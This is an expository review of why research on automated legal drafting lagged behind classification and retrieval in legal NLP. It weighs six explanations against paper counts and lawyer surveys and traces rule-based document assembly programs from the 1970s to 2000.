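# Why Legal Drafting Came Late to Natural Language Processing Research

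## What legal drafting is and why its late arrival needs explaining

Legal drafting is writing a legal document for use in a particular matter, such as a contract between two companies, a pleading (in which a party sets out its case to a court), a judgment, a treaty, a patent claim or a statute. Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and legal NLP applies its statistical and machine-learning methods to legal texts. For most of the field's history, researchers built systems that sorted legal documents, searched them, extracted facts from them and predicted court decisions. Research on systems that write legal documents was rare until about 2022 and has grown quickly since.

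This late arrival seems odd because lawyers spend so much of their day writing documents. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of contract clauses, cites a 2023 survey in which 43% of corporate counsel spent at least half their time on tasks such as drafting, editing and negotiating contracts. Companies have also sold lawyers template-filling programs for decades. *Law and Word Order* (Dale, 2018), a review of commercial legal software, counts these programs among the earliest commercial systems for generating language. Yet in 2021, *CLAUSEREC* (Aggarwal, Garimella and colleagues) reported that NLP researchers had done very little work on contracts and even less on generating them.

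Legal drafting appears late partly because of how the field is defined. *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain* (Hartung, Katz and colleagues, 2023), a survey whose updated version covers 932 papers from 2013 to 2024, excludes work that relies only on symbolic logic, so it leaves out research on drafting purely by hand-written rules. This definition does not explain the rest of the gap, since statistical researchers had the same legal texts and mostly chose to label them instead of working on drafting.

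### How lawyers draft

Lawyers rarely draft from scratch. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they find an earlier clause that did a similar job, which they call a precedent, and revise it. Some trades publish model contracts for this purpose, and the Institution of Electrical Engineers issued the first edition of one in 1903. *A Constraint-Driven System for Contract Assembly*, which describes a drafting program built around such forms, gives an example of a contract based on the Institution's form. Its drafters had replaced the clause on which document prevails when the contract documents conflict. Adams Drafting, in *“The Music Man” and the Traditional Approach to Training in Contract Drafting*, complains that junior lawyers get little instruction and learn by copying precedent contracts over and over.

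The precedent was written for a different deal, so the lawyer has to adapt it to the current client's aims. A cap on liability that suited a seller will not suit a buyer. The lawyer then has to make sure the altered text is consistent and complete. *The Representation of Legal Contracts* treats this as the task of a separate level of drafting, which concerns the wording of individual provisions. Contracts rely on defined terms and on phrases such as "except as set forth in Sections 9 and 11(a)", which may refer to text many pages away. According to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), drafters who renumber a section often miss some of the references to it, leaving cross-references that are wrong or make no sense.

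Legal effect is harder to check than numbering. Wang and colleagues print a lawyer's corrections to a clause in which a language model limited a seller's liability. The clause is fluent and reads like ordinary contract language, but it contains two mistakes. It began "Notwithstanding any provision to the contrary in this Agreement", which gave the cap priority over everything else, including the next subsection, which listed liabilities, such as fraud, that were supposed to be exempt from the cap. The model also set the cap at the purchase price *paid*. The lawyer objected that the buyer might not yet have paid in full. Under the model's wording, a buyer who had paid only a deposit could recover no more than the deposit.

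Not every part of a legal document needs this much care. Stanford Law School's *CodeX Machine Generated Legal Documents Project* (2021), an unfinished draft, divides the contents of legal documents into canned text, such as boilerplate; mechanical writing, such as filling blanks and carrying a term through a document; and bespoke writing, which calls for judgment about unusual facts. Pleadings can require a lot of bespoke writing. In the drafting task in *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal practice, much of the work comes before the writing begins. The model must work out which type of document the client needs, notice traps and inconsistencies in the client's account, and cite law currently in force.

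### One clause, four tasks

A clause in *ACORD*, from a 2018 development agreement, lets either party end the agreement at any time and for any reason with two weeks' written notice. Lawyers call this termination for convenience. NLP researchers could use the clause in four different ways.

Classification would give a contract clause a label from a fixed list, such as "termination" or "governing law". A computer can check the answer by comparing it with the label a person chose. Judgment prediction is also a form of classification, in which the text is an account of a case and the label is the court's decision.

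Retrieval takes a query, such as "termination for convenience", and returns existing clauses in order of relevance. The list that Wang and colleagues show for this query includes clauses with notice periods of 120, 60, 45 and 30 days, and two of them let only one side terminate. A lawyer might reuse one of these clauses, but still has to choose it and adapt it.

Summarisation would shorten the clause to something like "either side can leave on two weeks' notice". An evaluator can compare the summary with the original clause to check that it keeps what matters.

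A text generation system would write a new clause. Suppose the client is a supplier who must hire staff for the project and therefore wants four months' notice and payment for finished work. The system has to express those wishes in the agreement's defined terms without contradicting the sections on payment, notices and termination for breach. Two competent lawyers would write different clauses, so there is no single right answer to compare the output with. The output also has a different status from a label or a summary. Narayanan and Singh (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* that it may go straight into an agreement as operative legal language, meaning words that bind the parties.

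A document assembly program can produce such a clause without a trained model. It asks the user how many days' notice to require, fills the answer into a template, and includes or omits a payment sentence according to a fixed rule. This works as long as whoever wrote the template foresaw the supplier's request.

### Models and scores

Encoder models, of which BERT is the best known, dominated legal NLP in the years around 2020. An encoder model turns a passage into numbers that are useful for labelling or searching it. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), which presents a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models), describes the method. The model first learns to predict words hidden in a very large body of text from the words around them. Researchers then add a final layer with one output for each label and train the whole model on labelled examples.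 This training teaches BERT to fill a gap in a sentence but does not prepare it to write a page from beginning to end. *LexGLUE* notes that "understanding", a word in the benchmark's title, commonly refers in NLP to systems that analyse text and do not generate it.

A generative model such as GPT-2 learns to predict the next word from the words before it. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of those predictions:

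P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The software writes by picking a word, or often a piece of a word, according to the prediction, adding it to the text, and repeating. BART, another generative model, learns by taking a deliberately damaged passage and writing out the original.

Training either type of model from scratch on general text is expensive, and few groups do it. Most legal researchers fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised body of text, or corpus. For a BERT classifier, the corpus might be several thousand labelled clauses. For GPT-2, it might be the contracts themselves, which shift the model's predictions towards the phrasing of contracts.

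Researchers then need a way to score the output. For classification they can count correct labels, but for generated text they long relied on word-overlap scores, which compare the output with a reference text written by a person. BLEU measures what share of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, while ROUGE usually measures how much of the reference occurs in the output. Suppose the reference is "Either party may terminate this Agreement on thirty days' written notice", and a model writes the same sentence with "ninety" instead of "thirty". Ten of the eleven words and eight of the ten pairs of neighbouring words match, so the score is high even though the notice period has tripled.

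### A short chronology

Legal expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, were an active subject in the 1970s and 1980s, and *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) dates the ready availability of document automation to the 1980s. NLP moved from rules to statistics in the 1990s and to neural networks in the 2010s, as Hartung and colleagues recount, and legal NLP followed, usually some time after each method first appeared. Statistical classification of legal texts was well established by 2016, when the first experiments in writing them with neural networks began. These experiments preceded BERT, which appeared in 2018 and led to several years of work on encoder models for law. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought general-purpose language models to a wide public. By October 2026, models could be tested on drafting an entire contract. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which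 presents an open model for Japanese law, scores drafts by checking each row of a term sheet, the list of agreed points, against the finished text. The best version of the model scored 0.829 out of 1.

### Six proposed explanations

Six explanations for the delay have been proposed or follow from what researchers and practitioners have written. All six could be true, but they have different implications. If weak models were the only cause, research on drafting should have taken off once models could write, whatever data was available. If the cause was a lack of drafts to learn from, a better model trained on the same public text should have made much less difference.

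1. Models could not write well enough. Stanford Law School's 2021 draft called bespoke legal writing by machine "unrealistic with today's technology", and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models, observed that they struggled with long inputs and outputs, when a brief to the US Supreme Court can run to 15,000 words.

2. Drafts, and the instructions behind them, were not available as training data. Chalkidis and colleagues point to owners who treat contracts as trade secrets, and *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) to popular datasets that hold the words of judges and lack the arguments of lawyers. Even a public contract does not show what the client asked for.

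3. Nobody could score a draft cheaply. *MultiLegalPile* (2023), which introduced a large legal corpus, mentions the absence of established legal benchmarks for generation as one reason for testing its models on labelling tasks. Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BriefMe*, recruited experts to rate headings for legal briefs (written arguments to a court) and found their ratings often inconsistent.

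4. Researchers chose tasks that suited NLP and not lawyers. Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *The Law and NLP*, make this case most directly: in their view the field tends to run generic tasks and familiar methods on legal data, and so fails to develop many applications that lawyers would find useful.

5. Templates already served routine drafting. This is an inference from accounts of the software more than a thesis that anyone has defended at length. Lauritsen and Westermann call the technology mature and report that one free American service has delivered over a million document packages in each of the last several years.

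6. Errors cost too much, and professional duties discouraged use. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of language models in contract drafting to the risk of hallucination, meaning that a model invents facts or law. Hartung and colleagues list professional regulation among the obstacles to better legal services, and Lauritsen and Westermann expect that software which helps a litigant word a statement may face attack as the unauthorised practice of law.

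## Counts of research papers and surveys of lawyers

Explanation 4, that researchers chose tasks to suit NLP and not lawyers, assumes that researchers worked mostly on things other than drafting and that lawyers would have liked them to work on drafting. Several groups have sorted the field's papers by task, and some have also asked lawyers what they want. The paper counts agree with one another fairly well, but the lawyers' answers do not.

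### What researchers wrote about

The largest count by human readers is the survey of 932 papers by Hartung and colleagues. They searched 21 conferences and journals, including the main NLP conferences and the specialist meetings on AI and law, as well as databases such as Google Scholar and SSRN. They also followed citations to papers they had missed. With help from legally trained research assistants, they screened the list by hand, keeping technical papers written for legal practitioners or scholars and dropping essays, commentary and blog posts. They also dropped work on financial documents. These can be almost indistinguishable from legal documents, but the work on them usually has a different readership.

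They then sorted the papers into seven kinds of engineering task:

- classification, including the prediction of court outcomes
- information extraction, such as finding the events mentioned in a text
- information retrieval, including question answering
- summarisation
- pre-processing, such as anonymisation and translation
- resources, such as datasets, benchmarks and code
- text generation, which they describe as the automated drafting of legal documents

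The description of text generation matters because other researchers count summaries and translations as generated text, and a field can produce many of both without drafting any contracts.

In the 2023 version of the survey, which covered just over 600 papers from 2013 to 2022, Hartung and colleagues found little work on text generation or summarisation compared with classification and information extraction. ChatGPT had been out for a few months, and because of the attention it was getting, they expected "a marked increase" in text generation papers over the next decade. After adding two more years of papers, they report that text generation has already grown remarkably since 2022, and that summarisation has grown too, but less.

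Some of this growth reflects the growth of the whole field, which published nearly seven times as many papers in 2024 as in 2013. More than a third of the 932 papers appeared after 2022. The labelling also changed. Before 2018 almost every paper fell under a single task, whereas in 2023 and 2024 more than half fell under two or more. A paper that uses a language model to classify some clauses and then write a few would count towards both tasks. So the number of papers mainly about drafting has probably risen less steeply than the number that carry the label.

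The survey's scope also makes research on drafting look more recent than it is. The survey excludes purely rule-based work and papers not written in English, and it starts in 2013, so it misses the drafting programs of earlier decades. These limits mostly affect estimates of when research on drafting began. They matter less for comparing tasks within the period, when classification was plainly far ahead.

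By citation counts from September 2025, none of the thirty most cited papers in the updated survey is about drafting either. The most cited is *LEGAL-BERT* (2020), which presents an encoder model for legal text. Nine, judging by their titles, predict court decisions or criminal charges, and several others are datasets for classification or extraction. Most drafting papers are new and have had little time to collect citations, but age does not seem to fully explain their absence. Hartung and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a paper's age and its citations (0.281), and four papers from 2023 or 2024 made the list. All four are about large language models, including *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, which is third.

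The 2023 version did have one drafting paper in its top thirty, Lee and Hsiang's 2020 experiment in writing patent claims with GPT-2, at number 13. It may have dropped off the later list because the ranking method changed, rather than because people lost interest. The earlier list adjusted citations for age, while the later one ranks papers by total citations, which favours older work.

### The case against judgment prediction

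Mahari and colleagues read a smaller set of 171 papers, all of which cite a 2020 overview of the field by Zhong, Xiao and colleagues. They started with ten possible research aims from the overview, added others when a paper did not fit, and reconsidered the list after every twenty papers. A paper could have several aims. The most common was judgment prediction, which they found in 20% of the papers.

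That figure may be too high for the field as a whole. Judgment prediction is one of the main tasks the 2020 overview discusses, so people working on it had more reason to cite the overview than people working on contracts did. Drafting was not among the ten initial aims. Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed the citations of a single paper, but they think their findings hold more widely and point out that the larger survey also found classification to be the most popular task.

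Mahari and colleagues first object to how researchers usually set up judgment prediction. A program predicts the decision in a case from the facts given in the court's written opinion. But the judge who wrote the opinion usually told the facts with the outcome in mind, so the program works from an account that already points towards that outcome. A lawyer advising a client before trial has no such account. Mahari and colleagues add that a model trained on the US Supreme Court would be of little use to most lawyers, whose cases will never reach it. The Court's reasoning may also differ from that of lower courts, and the model may simply learn the habits of particular judges. If courts relied on such predictions, biased ones could do great harm.

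They accept that prediction has some uses. It might help with small disputes that would otherwise never reach a court, show a litigant how a certain judge tends to rule, or reveal existing bias. But they object to treating prediction as a model of how the law ought to apply to the facts, when few lawyers need such a thing.

Drafting, by contrast, is on their list of tasks that could help lawyers. One form they think researchers have neglected is a system that searches a law firm's private records for relevant past work and writes a new document from what it finds. Lawyers already do something close to this by hand when they adapt a precedent. Such a system would need access to confidential files, which academic researchers seldom have.

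Mahari and colleagues offer two further signs that NLP researchers and lawyers have little to do with each other. Only 10% of the papers they read were primarily interdisciplinary, and only one law review article cited the 2020 overview. The law review count is weak evidence, because practising lawyers could learn about useful software from a vendor or colleague without any law professor citing the research behind it.

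### What the senior attorneys asked for

The same paper contains a survey of lawyers, but its results are weak evidence of a demand for drafting. In 2023 the lead author asked over 50 senior attorneys from 17 countries, all in a Harvard Law School programme for law firm leaders, to name one thing they would love generative AI to make easier. Mahari and colleagues print all 59 answers. By their tally, 42 concerned document review and summarisation, 14 concerned time entry, billing and similar administration, and 11 concerned legal or regulatory research. A category that combines document generation with summaries of several documents had 3 answers, and predicting or simulating legal outcomes had 2.

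In the paper's body, Mahari and colleagues cite this survey as a sign that document review and generation appear critical to many practitioners. The answers support the claim about review. As for generation, one attorney wanted help writing briefs, one wanted help with first drafts of letters to the media, one wanted help with a first draft of a research memo, and nobody asked for help writing a contract.

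The wording of the question may have influenced the answers. It gave "document review" and "time entry" as examples, and these were the two most common kinds of answer. It also gave "responding to a motion", which is a drafting task, but nobody mentioned it. Because the question asked for only one task, an attorney who most wanted help with review but would also have liked help with drafting had no particular reason to mention drafting. Senior attorneys in large firms may also leave much of the first drafting to juniors, which would make them the wrong people to ask about it.

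Still, taken as it stands, the survey supports only part of explanation 4. It supports the complaint about judgment prediction, which almost nobody asked for. It does not show that researchers ignored lawyers' wishes by labelling documents. Document review means reading many documents to find the relevant ones and the relevant passages in them. That is largely classification and information extraction, which most of the field was already doing.

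### The Munich studies

German lawyers gave a different answer. Vladika, Preis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards A Structured Overview of Use Cases for Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 49 papers and interviewed 18 people: ten attorneys, four judges, two notaries and two law students. They asked open questions, such as which repetitive tasks filled the working day and where the interviewee saw future uses for legal technology. They then counted how often each of 22 uses came up in the papers and in the interviews. Some of the results were:

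| Use | Papers (of 49) | Interviewees (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Contract generation | 1 | 10 |
| Document classification | 10 | 0 |
| Information extraction | 12 | 8 |
| Summarisation | 5 | 3 |
| Automated legal decisions | 1 | 7 |
| Law firm management software | 1 | 12 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for explanation 4. Ten interviewees wanted software to generate contracts, but only one paper dealt with contract generation. Ten papers dealt with classifying documents, which no interviewee mentioned.

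Small numbers alone do not explain this gap. If the 49 papers were a random sample, one paper on contract generation would be compatible with a true share of up to about one in ten, still far below ten of 18 interviewees. But the papers were not randomly sampled. Vladika and colleagues searched four databases for fairly general terms, such as "NLP" together with "legal", and initially got 122 results. Their search could easily have missed a paper on writing patent claims that was not described as legal NLP.

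They also give a reason for the zero against classification other than researchers ignoring lawyers, which is that classification is often one component of something larger, such as search. A lawyer who wants to find old contracts faster will ask for better search, and will not think to ask for a program that sorts the contracts by type first, even if the search depends on it.

The other rows fit explanation 4 less well. Seven interviewees brought up automated legal decisions, unlike the attorneys at Harvard, who showed little interest in them, although the most common ethical concern in the German interviews was that a human should always make the final decision. The most popular wish was for office management software that kept billing, timekeeping and case files in one place, which NLP researchers could reasonably leave to others. Vladika and colleagues conclude that their interviewees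 expressed little need for large language models, so some of those who wanted contract generation may have been happy with a good template program.

A second study from the same group at the Technical University of Munich casts doubt on the comparison between classification and drafting. In *Legal AI Use Case Radar 2024 Report*, Meisenbacher, Machner and colleagues (2024) asked legal professionals in an online survey to rate the relevance of a list of possible uses. Document classification scored 4.90 and contract generation 4.29, so a task that no interviewee had mentioned scored higher than contract generation once lawyers saw it on a list. One would expect this result if classification is useful but easy to overlook. The report describes classification as a preparatory step that makes documents easier to find later.

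The report's findings on research match those of the interview study. The report scores academic interest at 4.80 for classification and 2.30 for contract generation. It lists six papers under classification and none under contract generation.

*Trend Analysis of NLP Utilization in the Legal Domain* (Sergoyan, 2025), a master's thesis from the same group, repeats the comparison with many more papers. Sergoyan collected 3,578 papers from four databases and the proceedings of a conference on AI and law, then fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to select those on legal NLP and label them by use. The model selected 988 papers and labelled 194 of them (19.6%) as document classification. A broad category, "document generation and assistance", received 120 labels, 6.2% of the total. Even if each label belonged to a different paper, the category would cover only 12% of the papers, and it includes summarisation,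 so the share for drafting must be lower.

Sergoyan then asked twelve practitioners, ten of them attorneys, to rank seven categories of use. Document generation and assistance came first with an average rank of 1.42, and the next category averaged 3.67. Legal decision making and dispute resolution came last at 5.17. An attorney at a small firm complained about repetitive contract drafting and guessed that a generative tool built into the firm's workflow would cut overhead by at least 30%.

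But the winning category again includes summarisation, which accounted for some of its votes. For example, the head of a large company's legal department wanted quick overviews of complicated regulations, which would have counted as review and summarisation in the Harvard survey. The two surveys may disagree partly because Mahari and colleagues grouped summarisation with document review, while Sergoyan grouped it with drafting. In both surveys, the category that included summarisation won.

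The thesis is also not an independent check on the earlier interviews. Vladika and Meisenbacher advised Sergoyan, the thesis uses their group's list of categories, and two of the twelve practitioners had taken part in the group's previous studies. Sergoyan approached 76 people, mostly through LinkedIn and personal referrals, to find the twelve, and lawyers who agree to talk about AI may be more enthusiastic about it than other lawyers.

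Sergoyan found a clear upward trend in the number of papers on eight uses, including document classification, summarisation and judges' decision making, but not on contract generation. This seems to contradict the survey of 932 papers, in which Hartung and colleagues found remarkable growth in text generation. The two studies most likely measured different things. Sergoyan looked for steady growth over many years, and a burst of papers that began in 2022 could fail that test, particularly in a small category. The figures for contract generation are also less certain than most, because the test set used to check the model's labels contained only two papers on it.

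### Did researchers choose the wrong tasks?

The first claim behind explanation 4 is sound, since every count shows a lot of classification and, until recently, very little drafting. The second claim is weaker. Some lawyers wanted drafting badly, others hardly mentioned it, and the online survey suggests that lawyers value classification when it is described to them. Judgment prediction is the best example of a task that is popular with researchers but that few lawyers want, and the German interviews are evidence against even that example. All of these groups of lawyers were small, and none was chosen to represent the profession.

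This evidence also all dates from after the release of ChatGPT. The Harvard survey is from 2023 and asked specifically about generative AI, the Munich project began in early 2023, and Sergoyan's interviews came later still. Researchers made the choices in question years earlier, when few lawyers had seen a computer write a passable paragraph. Someone who asked for contract generation in 2023 might not have thought of it in 2018, so these surveys cannot establish that researchers were ignoring a demand at the time.

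Even if lawyers had wanted drafting tools all along, the gap between what they wanted and what researchers studied would not explain why it existed. Researchers might have known that lawyers wanted contracts written, but avoided the problem because their models were not good enough, or because they had no drafts to train on and no way to score the results. The German interviews suggest other obstacles. One attorney told Vladika and colleagues that a tool would need to be more than 98% accurate, because lawyers are personally liable for its mistakes. A notary could not use cloud services at all, since no client data was supposed to leave the premises. An NLP researcher who understood both of these needs would still have had no means of building a tool to meet them.

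The timing of the change is better evidence than the gap. Research on drafting picked up when general-purpose language models became widely available, as we would expect if earlier models could not write well enough (explanation 1). If researchers' poor understanding of lawyers had been the obstacle, the research should have picked up as the two groups came into closer contact.

This does not fully rule out explanation 4. A weaker version is that legal NLP follows the rest of NLP and pays little attention to lawyers. New methods have usually caught on late in legal research, though Hartung and colleagues found that the delay was getting shorter. On this view, researchers in 2019 classified legal texts rather than drafting them because NLP was good at classification, and they turned to drafting in 2023 because the rest of the field was generating text. Counts of papers cannot separate this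 version from explanation 1, because both predict a rise at the same time.

All the counts also leave out unpublished work by companies and law firms, which Mahari and colleagues concede may be closer to what lawyers need. Meisenbacher and colleagues came across some of this work in the spring of 2024. One large German firm had anonymised its documents and was developing a tool that used GPT-4 to generate new ones from them. The mergers and acquisitions department of another was trying out a product that adapts clauses from old contracts to new deals.

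Legal institutions were also partly responsible for the lack of contact. In their 2023 version, Hartung and colleagues describe publishers, law firms and courts as historically uninterested in legal NLP research, though these institutions often hold vast collections of data. Anyone who wanted to study drafting in 2019 would have needed some of those documents, but the institutions were not offering them.

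## Rule-based drafting programs from the 1970s to the 1990s

Document assembly programs don't need a large collection of contracts to learn from. Lawyers and computer scientists were building them in the 1970s, long before legal NLP researchers took up text generation, although the largest count of legal NLP papers excludes them. If these programs drafted well enough, researchers may have seen little reason to look for another method (explanation 5).

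### Layman Allen's logic

In 1957 Layman Allen, later a law professor at the University of Michigan, published an article recommending symbolic logic for drafting and interpreting legal documents. Legal sentences often leave it unclear how their conditions fit together. For example, a contract might let a buyer cancel "if the goods are late and damaged or incomplete". If the goods arrive on time but incomplete, the buyer can cancel if the clause means "(late and damaged) or incomplete", but not if it means "late and (damaged or incomplete)". Allen's method, normalised drafting, sets out each condition separately and shows how it connects to the others, so the drafter has to choose one reading. Allen tested students on normalised statutes over nine years and reported that they worked 20% faster and 30% more accurately with them (Sprowl, 1979, *Automating the Legal Reasoning Process*).

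A computer can also follow rules written in this way. James Sprowl, a former patent lawyer, was working at the American Bar Foundation, which had begun a modest study of whether a computer could assemble standard wills, trusts and complaints. With Allen's help, he developed a restricted form of English in which a lawyer could write both the forms and the legal rules for completing them. An earlier program, JUDITH, had used normalised statutes to question its user and reach legal conclusions. Sprowl's program, the ABF processor, used such rules to produce a document.

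### How the ABF processor drafted a will

The lawyer began by typing out a form with the variable parts in square brackets. Sprowl borrowed this notation from ordinary typed forms, which already had gaps such as "[the name of the testator]", the testator being the person making the will. Here is a short will in the same style, with a guardian clause that should appear only if the client has minor children:

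> I, [the name of the testator], of [the testator's home city], make this my last will. I leave everything I own to [the name of the beneficiary]. [IF the testator has minor children] I appoint [the name of the guardian] as guardian of my minor children. [ENDIF]

The program turned this form into a finished will as follows:

1. It copied the text outside the brackets until it reached the first bracket.
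2. It searched its library, a set of stored forms, rules and data, for an entry called "the name of the testator". If it found none, it made a question out of the words in the bracket and put it to the lawyer or secretary at the keyboard.
3. It inserted the answer and stored it, so that it could fill in the same item later without asking again.
4. At IF, it needed a yes or a no, so it asked whether the testator had minor children.
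5. If the answer was yes, it carried on into the guardian clause and asked for the guardian's name. If the answer was no, it jumped to ENDIF. The clause did not appear, and the question about the guardian never came up.

Nobody had to write the questions or decide their order, although a lawyer could replace a clumsy question with a better one. A lawyer could also add a rule to the library later, such as one that defined "the testator has minor children" as true if the youngest child is under 18. The program would then ask for the child's age and work out the answer. If the lawyer deleted the rule, the program would go back to asking whether there were minor children. Most programs of the time stopped when they came to an undefined item, or gave it an arbitrary value. Sprowl's approach let a lawyer start with a working form and add the legal reasoning gradually.

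The prototype had a serious flaw. To save computing time, it compared only the first eight characters of each item, ignoring spaces, so it treated "the name of the testator" and "the name of the guardian" as the same item. If the testator in the will above was Mary Jones, the will would have left her property to herself and made her the guardian of her own children. Users avoided the problem by putting a short label in front of each item.

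Sprowl designed the language to make templates cheap to set up, even if that made them slower to run. A payroll program runs for years, so its designers try to reduce the running costs. But if a small firm spends $2,000 setting up a will system and uses it for 100 wills, each will costs $20 in set-up and perhaps $1 in running costs. Halving the set-up cost would be worthwhile even if the running cost quadrupled. The law also changes, so the firm must keep paying someone to revise the template. Sprowl reports that students took about 12 hours to build a system that could conduct a 45-minute interview for a tax return.

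### The test in a law school clinic

Sprowl and Staudt (1981), in *Computerizing Client Services in the Law School Teaching Clinic*, describe the first use of the processor with a clinic's clients. They tested whether attorneys and secretaries could build drafting systems themselves at the Legal Services Center of Chicago-Kent College of Law, which served low- and moderate-income people. Sprowl taught the staff and some law students to use the language, and they then built systems for the clinic's common types of case. A foundation for legal education authorised $100,000 for this and other experiments in automating the clinic.

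Robert Seibel, an attorney who had specialised in estate planning at a large Boston firm, built the will system. He started in January 1979 with no experience of computers. His time sheets show about 135 hours on all his drafting systems up to August, but he thought he had probably spent longer. He agreed that 200 hours was a reasonable upper limit for the will system alone. The clinic was opening about 20 new cases a month for wills and simple estate planning. If it had used the system for all of them, 200 hours of development time would have averaged 50 minutes per case over the first year.

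Once the system was running, assembling a will normally took five or ten minutes. It could take 30 or 40 minutes late in the afternoon or at the end of term, when many students were using the Northwestern University computer that the clinic connected to by telephone.

The other systems had mixed results. The clinic used one in 1979 for 70 clients who needed uncontested guardianship papers, for example because a single parent was joining the armed forces. Each case needed four documents of at most a page each, and Sprowl and Staudt concede that the system had no great advantage over typing them by hand. Template authors, like lawyers drafting contracts, apparently did better with a precedent to copy. Seibel had started from a model system that someone had given him. Another attorney's first attempt at a divorce system failed, and her second succeeded partly because she could build on the first.

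The clinic did not automate its employment discrimination and criminal cases because it handled too few similar ones. For example, it filed too few motions to exclude evidence in criminal trials to justify a template, though Sprowl and Staudt thought that defence attorneys across Cook County filed plenty and could share one. This suggests that a document could suit a template and still not be worth automating for a small practice.

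Sprowl and Staudt considered the experiment quite successful, and the clinic kept using the computer. But Sprowl had invented the processor and taught the classes himself, and the grant covered costs that a small firm would have had to pay. After storage charges passed $500 a month, the clinic changed how it stored documents. This made the commands more complicated, and all the trainees in one group found them frustrating.

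### Security agreements

Legal Management Systems, a company in Ann Arbor, saw a prototype of the processor in 1977 and later sold an inexpensive law office computer that could assemble documents. In *The A-9*, Boyd and Saxon (1981) describe a program they built on this computer to draft security agreements, which give a lender rights over a borrower's property in case the borrower does not repay. The program is named after Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the American law that governs these agreements.

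In *Computer-aided Drafting of Legal Documents*, Saxon (1982) then designed a simple template language and used it for the same kind of agreement. One of his examples shows how similar the work could be to programming. The user types the names of a client's children one at a time, and the program prints "I have 2 children named: Charlie, Jimmy". The template for this sentence uses two counters and a variable to hold the comma between the names. A lawyer would probably write "Charlie and Jimmy", which would take another rule.

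### Programs that kept the reasons for a passage

A finished template contains its author's view of the law but may not record the reasons for it. In *A Theory Construction Approach to Legal Document Assembly*, a 1989 design from West Germany's national computer science centre, Gordon criticises commercial drafting programs for this, saying they have an interpretation of the law "burned-into" them. A lawyer who reads a statute differently has to reprogram the template. Gordon worried that lawyers under economic pressure would accept the template as it stood and neglect their duty to analyse the law.

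Gordon proposed to draft documents with the same methods used to construct legal arguments. A lawyer looks for an interpretation of the law and facts that favours the client, and the document depends on that interpretation. Gordon's program would therefore store each assumption separately. In one example, a divorce lawyer usually appears before the same family court, so the program would assume that a new petition will go there too. It would list this among the petition's assumptions so that the lawyer does not forget it. If the lawyer named another court, the program would rule out any version of the petition that relied on the original assumption. It could still reuse conclusions that did not depend on the choice of court, such as the address of the client's spouse.

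Like other drafting programs, Gordon's would put together stock passages and was not meant to write fluent sentences. Gordon admits that the results were often awkward, especially in German, where changing one noun can affect the endings of other words in the sentence. Alternatively, the program could produce an outline explaining what each passage should express, for the lawyer to write from. Gordon had only begun to build a prototype.

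*A Constraint-Driven System for Contract Assembly* gives another example of an unexplained change. The drafters of one engineering contract had changed a standard clause to say that the engineer "may", rather than "shall", notify the contractor of slow progress, but nothing in the contract explained why. The paper's program keeps every earlier version of a clause and encourages drafters to record why they made a change, so the next drafter can compare the versions and comments. The program also distinguishes compulsory parts of a contract from optional ones, but it does not analyse the wording of any clause, so a drafter who writes a new version has to make sure that it makes sense.

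Branting, Lester and Callaway (1998), in *Automating Judicial Document Drafting*, wanted to connect reasons to particular passages of text. They worked on a type of show-cause order in which a court tells a party to explain why it has jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the case. They represented an order as a tree, with the judge's goals and rhetorical moves as branches and the text as leaves. A simplified tree for an appeal filed too late might look like this:

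- Require the appellant to justify the appeal
  - Show that the appeal appears to be late
    - State the rule: "A party must appeal within 30 days of judgment."
    - Apply it to the facts: "The court entered judgment on 1 March, and the appellant filed on 15 April."
  - Give the order: "The appellant shall explain by 1 June why the court should not dismiss the appeal."

They derived a document grammar, a set of rules for building such trees, from the trees of two typical orders. They then used the grammar to generate a new order from the facts of a case. *Automated Drafting of Self-Explaining Documents* (Branting, Lester and Callaway, 1997) describes a prototype called DocuPlanner that could also use the tree to answer questions about why a passage was there and what justified its statements. In the tree above, a question about the date of judgment would lead to the branch showing that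 the appeal was late.

Branting, Lester and Callaway also think that automated drafting for judges had been held back because nobody had an explicit model of how a drafter's goals connect to the text meant to achieve them, or of the conventions of style and structure for each kind of document. This is closest to explanation 1, since a program without such a model could not write well, but it attributes the difficulty to a missing theory of documents. Their way of filling that gap took a lot of analysis. They used two orders to build a grammar for one fairly standard type of order, and a brief or a contract would have needed another grammar. Researchers later trained neural models on court opinions, and these models learned from the text without a hand-built grammar.

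### Legislation and the cost of knowledge

In *Computer Assisted Legislative Drafting in the Netherlands* (2000), Wim Voermans of Tilburg University doubted that anyone could build a complete model of legislative drafting. Writing a statute requires political, economic and common-sense judgments as well as legal ones, and Voermans considered this reasoning too varied and complex to represent in a computer. The program he described, LEDA, had the more modest purpose of showing officials the relevant drafting directives as they worked. The Dutch government had over 410 of these directives, filling more than 200 pages, and even experienced officials had trouble finding their way through them.

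The first part of LEDA, on preparation, took the official through questions such as whether existing law could already solve the problem, and helped to produce a policy memorandum or the skeleton of a bill. The second part set out the sections a bill might need, such as definitions and penalties, with checklists and model clauses for each. The official could change the order or switch the guidance off. LEDA also searched the draft for certain legal concepts. If it found wording that delegated a power to a minister, for example, it linked the passage to the directives on delegation. Voermans compares this to a spelling checker that marks points for attention.

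Dutch ministries used LEDA, and a commercial version became available to them in 2000. Voermans reports that an evaluation went well, though he helped develop the program. LEDA was an early drafting tool that used language processing, but it did so to check the text, and new wording still came from officials or model clauses.

In *Modelling the draughtman's craft*, Voermans criticises researchers who had applied AI to legislation for treating drafting much like applying the law. One Dutch system worked out the consequences of traffic regulations and another did the same for changes to social security law, but neither could help until someone had written a draft. Voermans found few attempts in this research to describe what drafters do.

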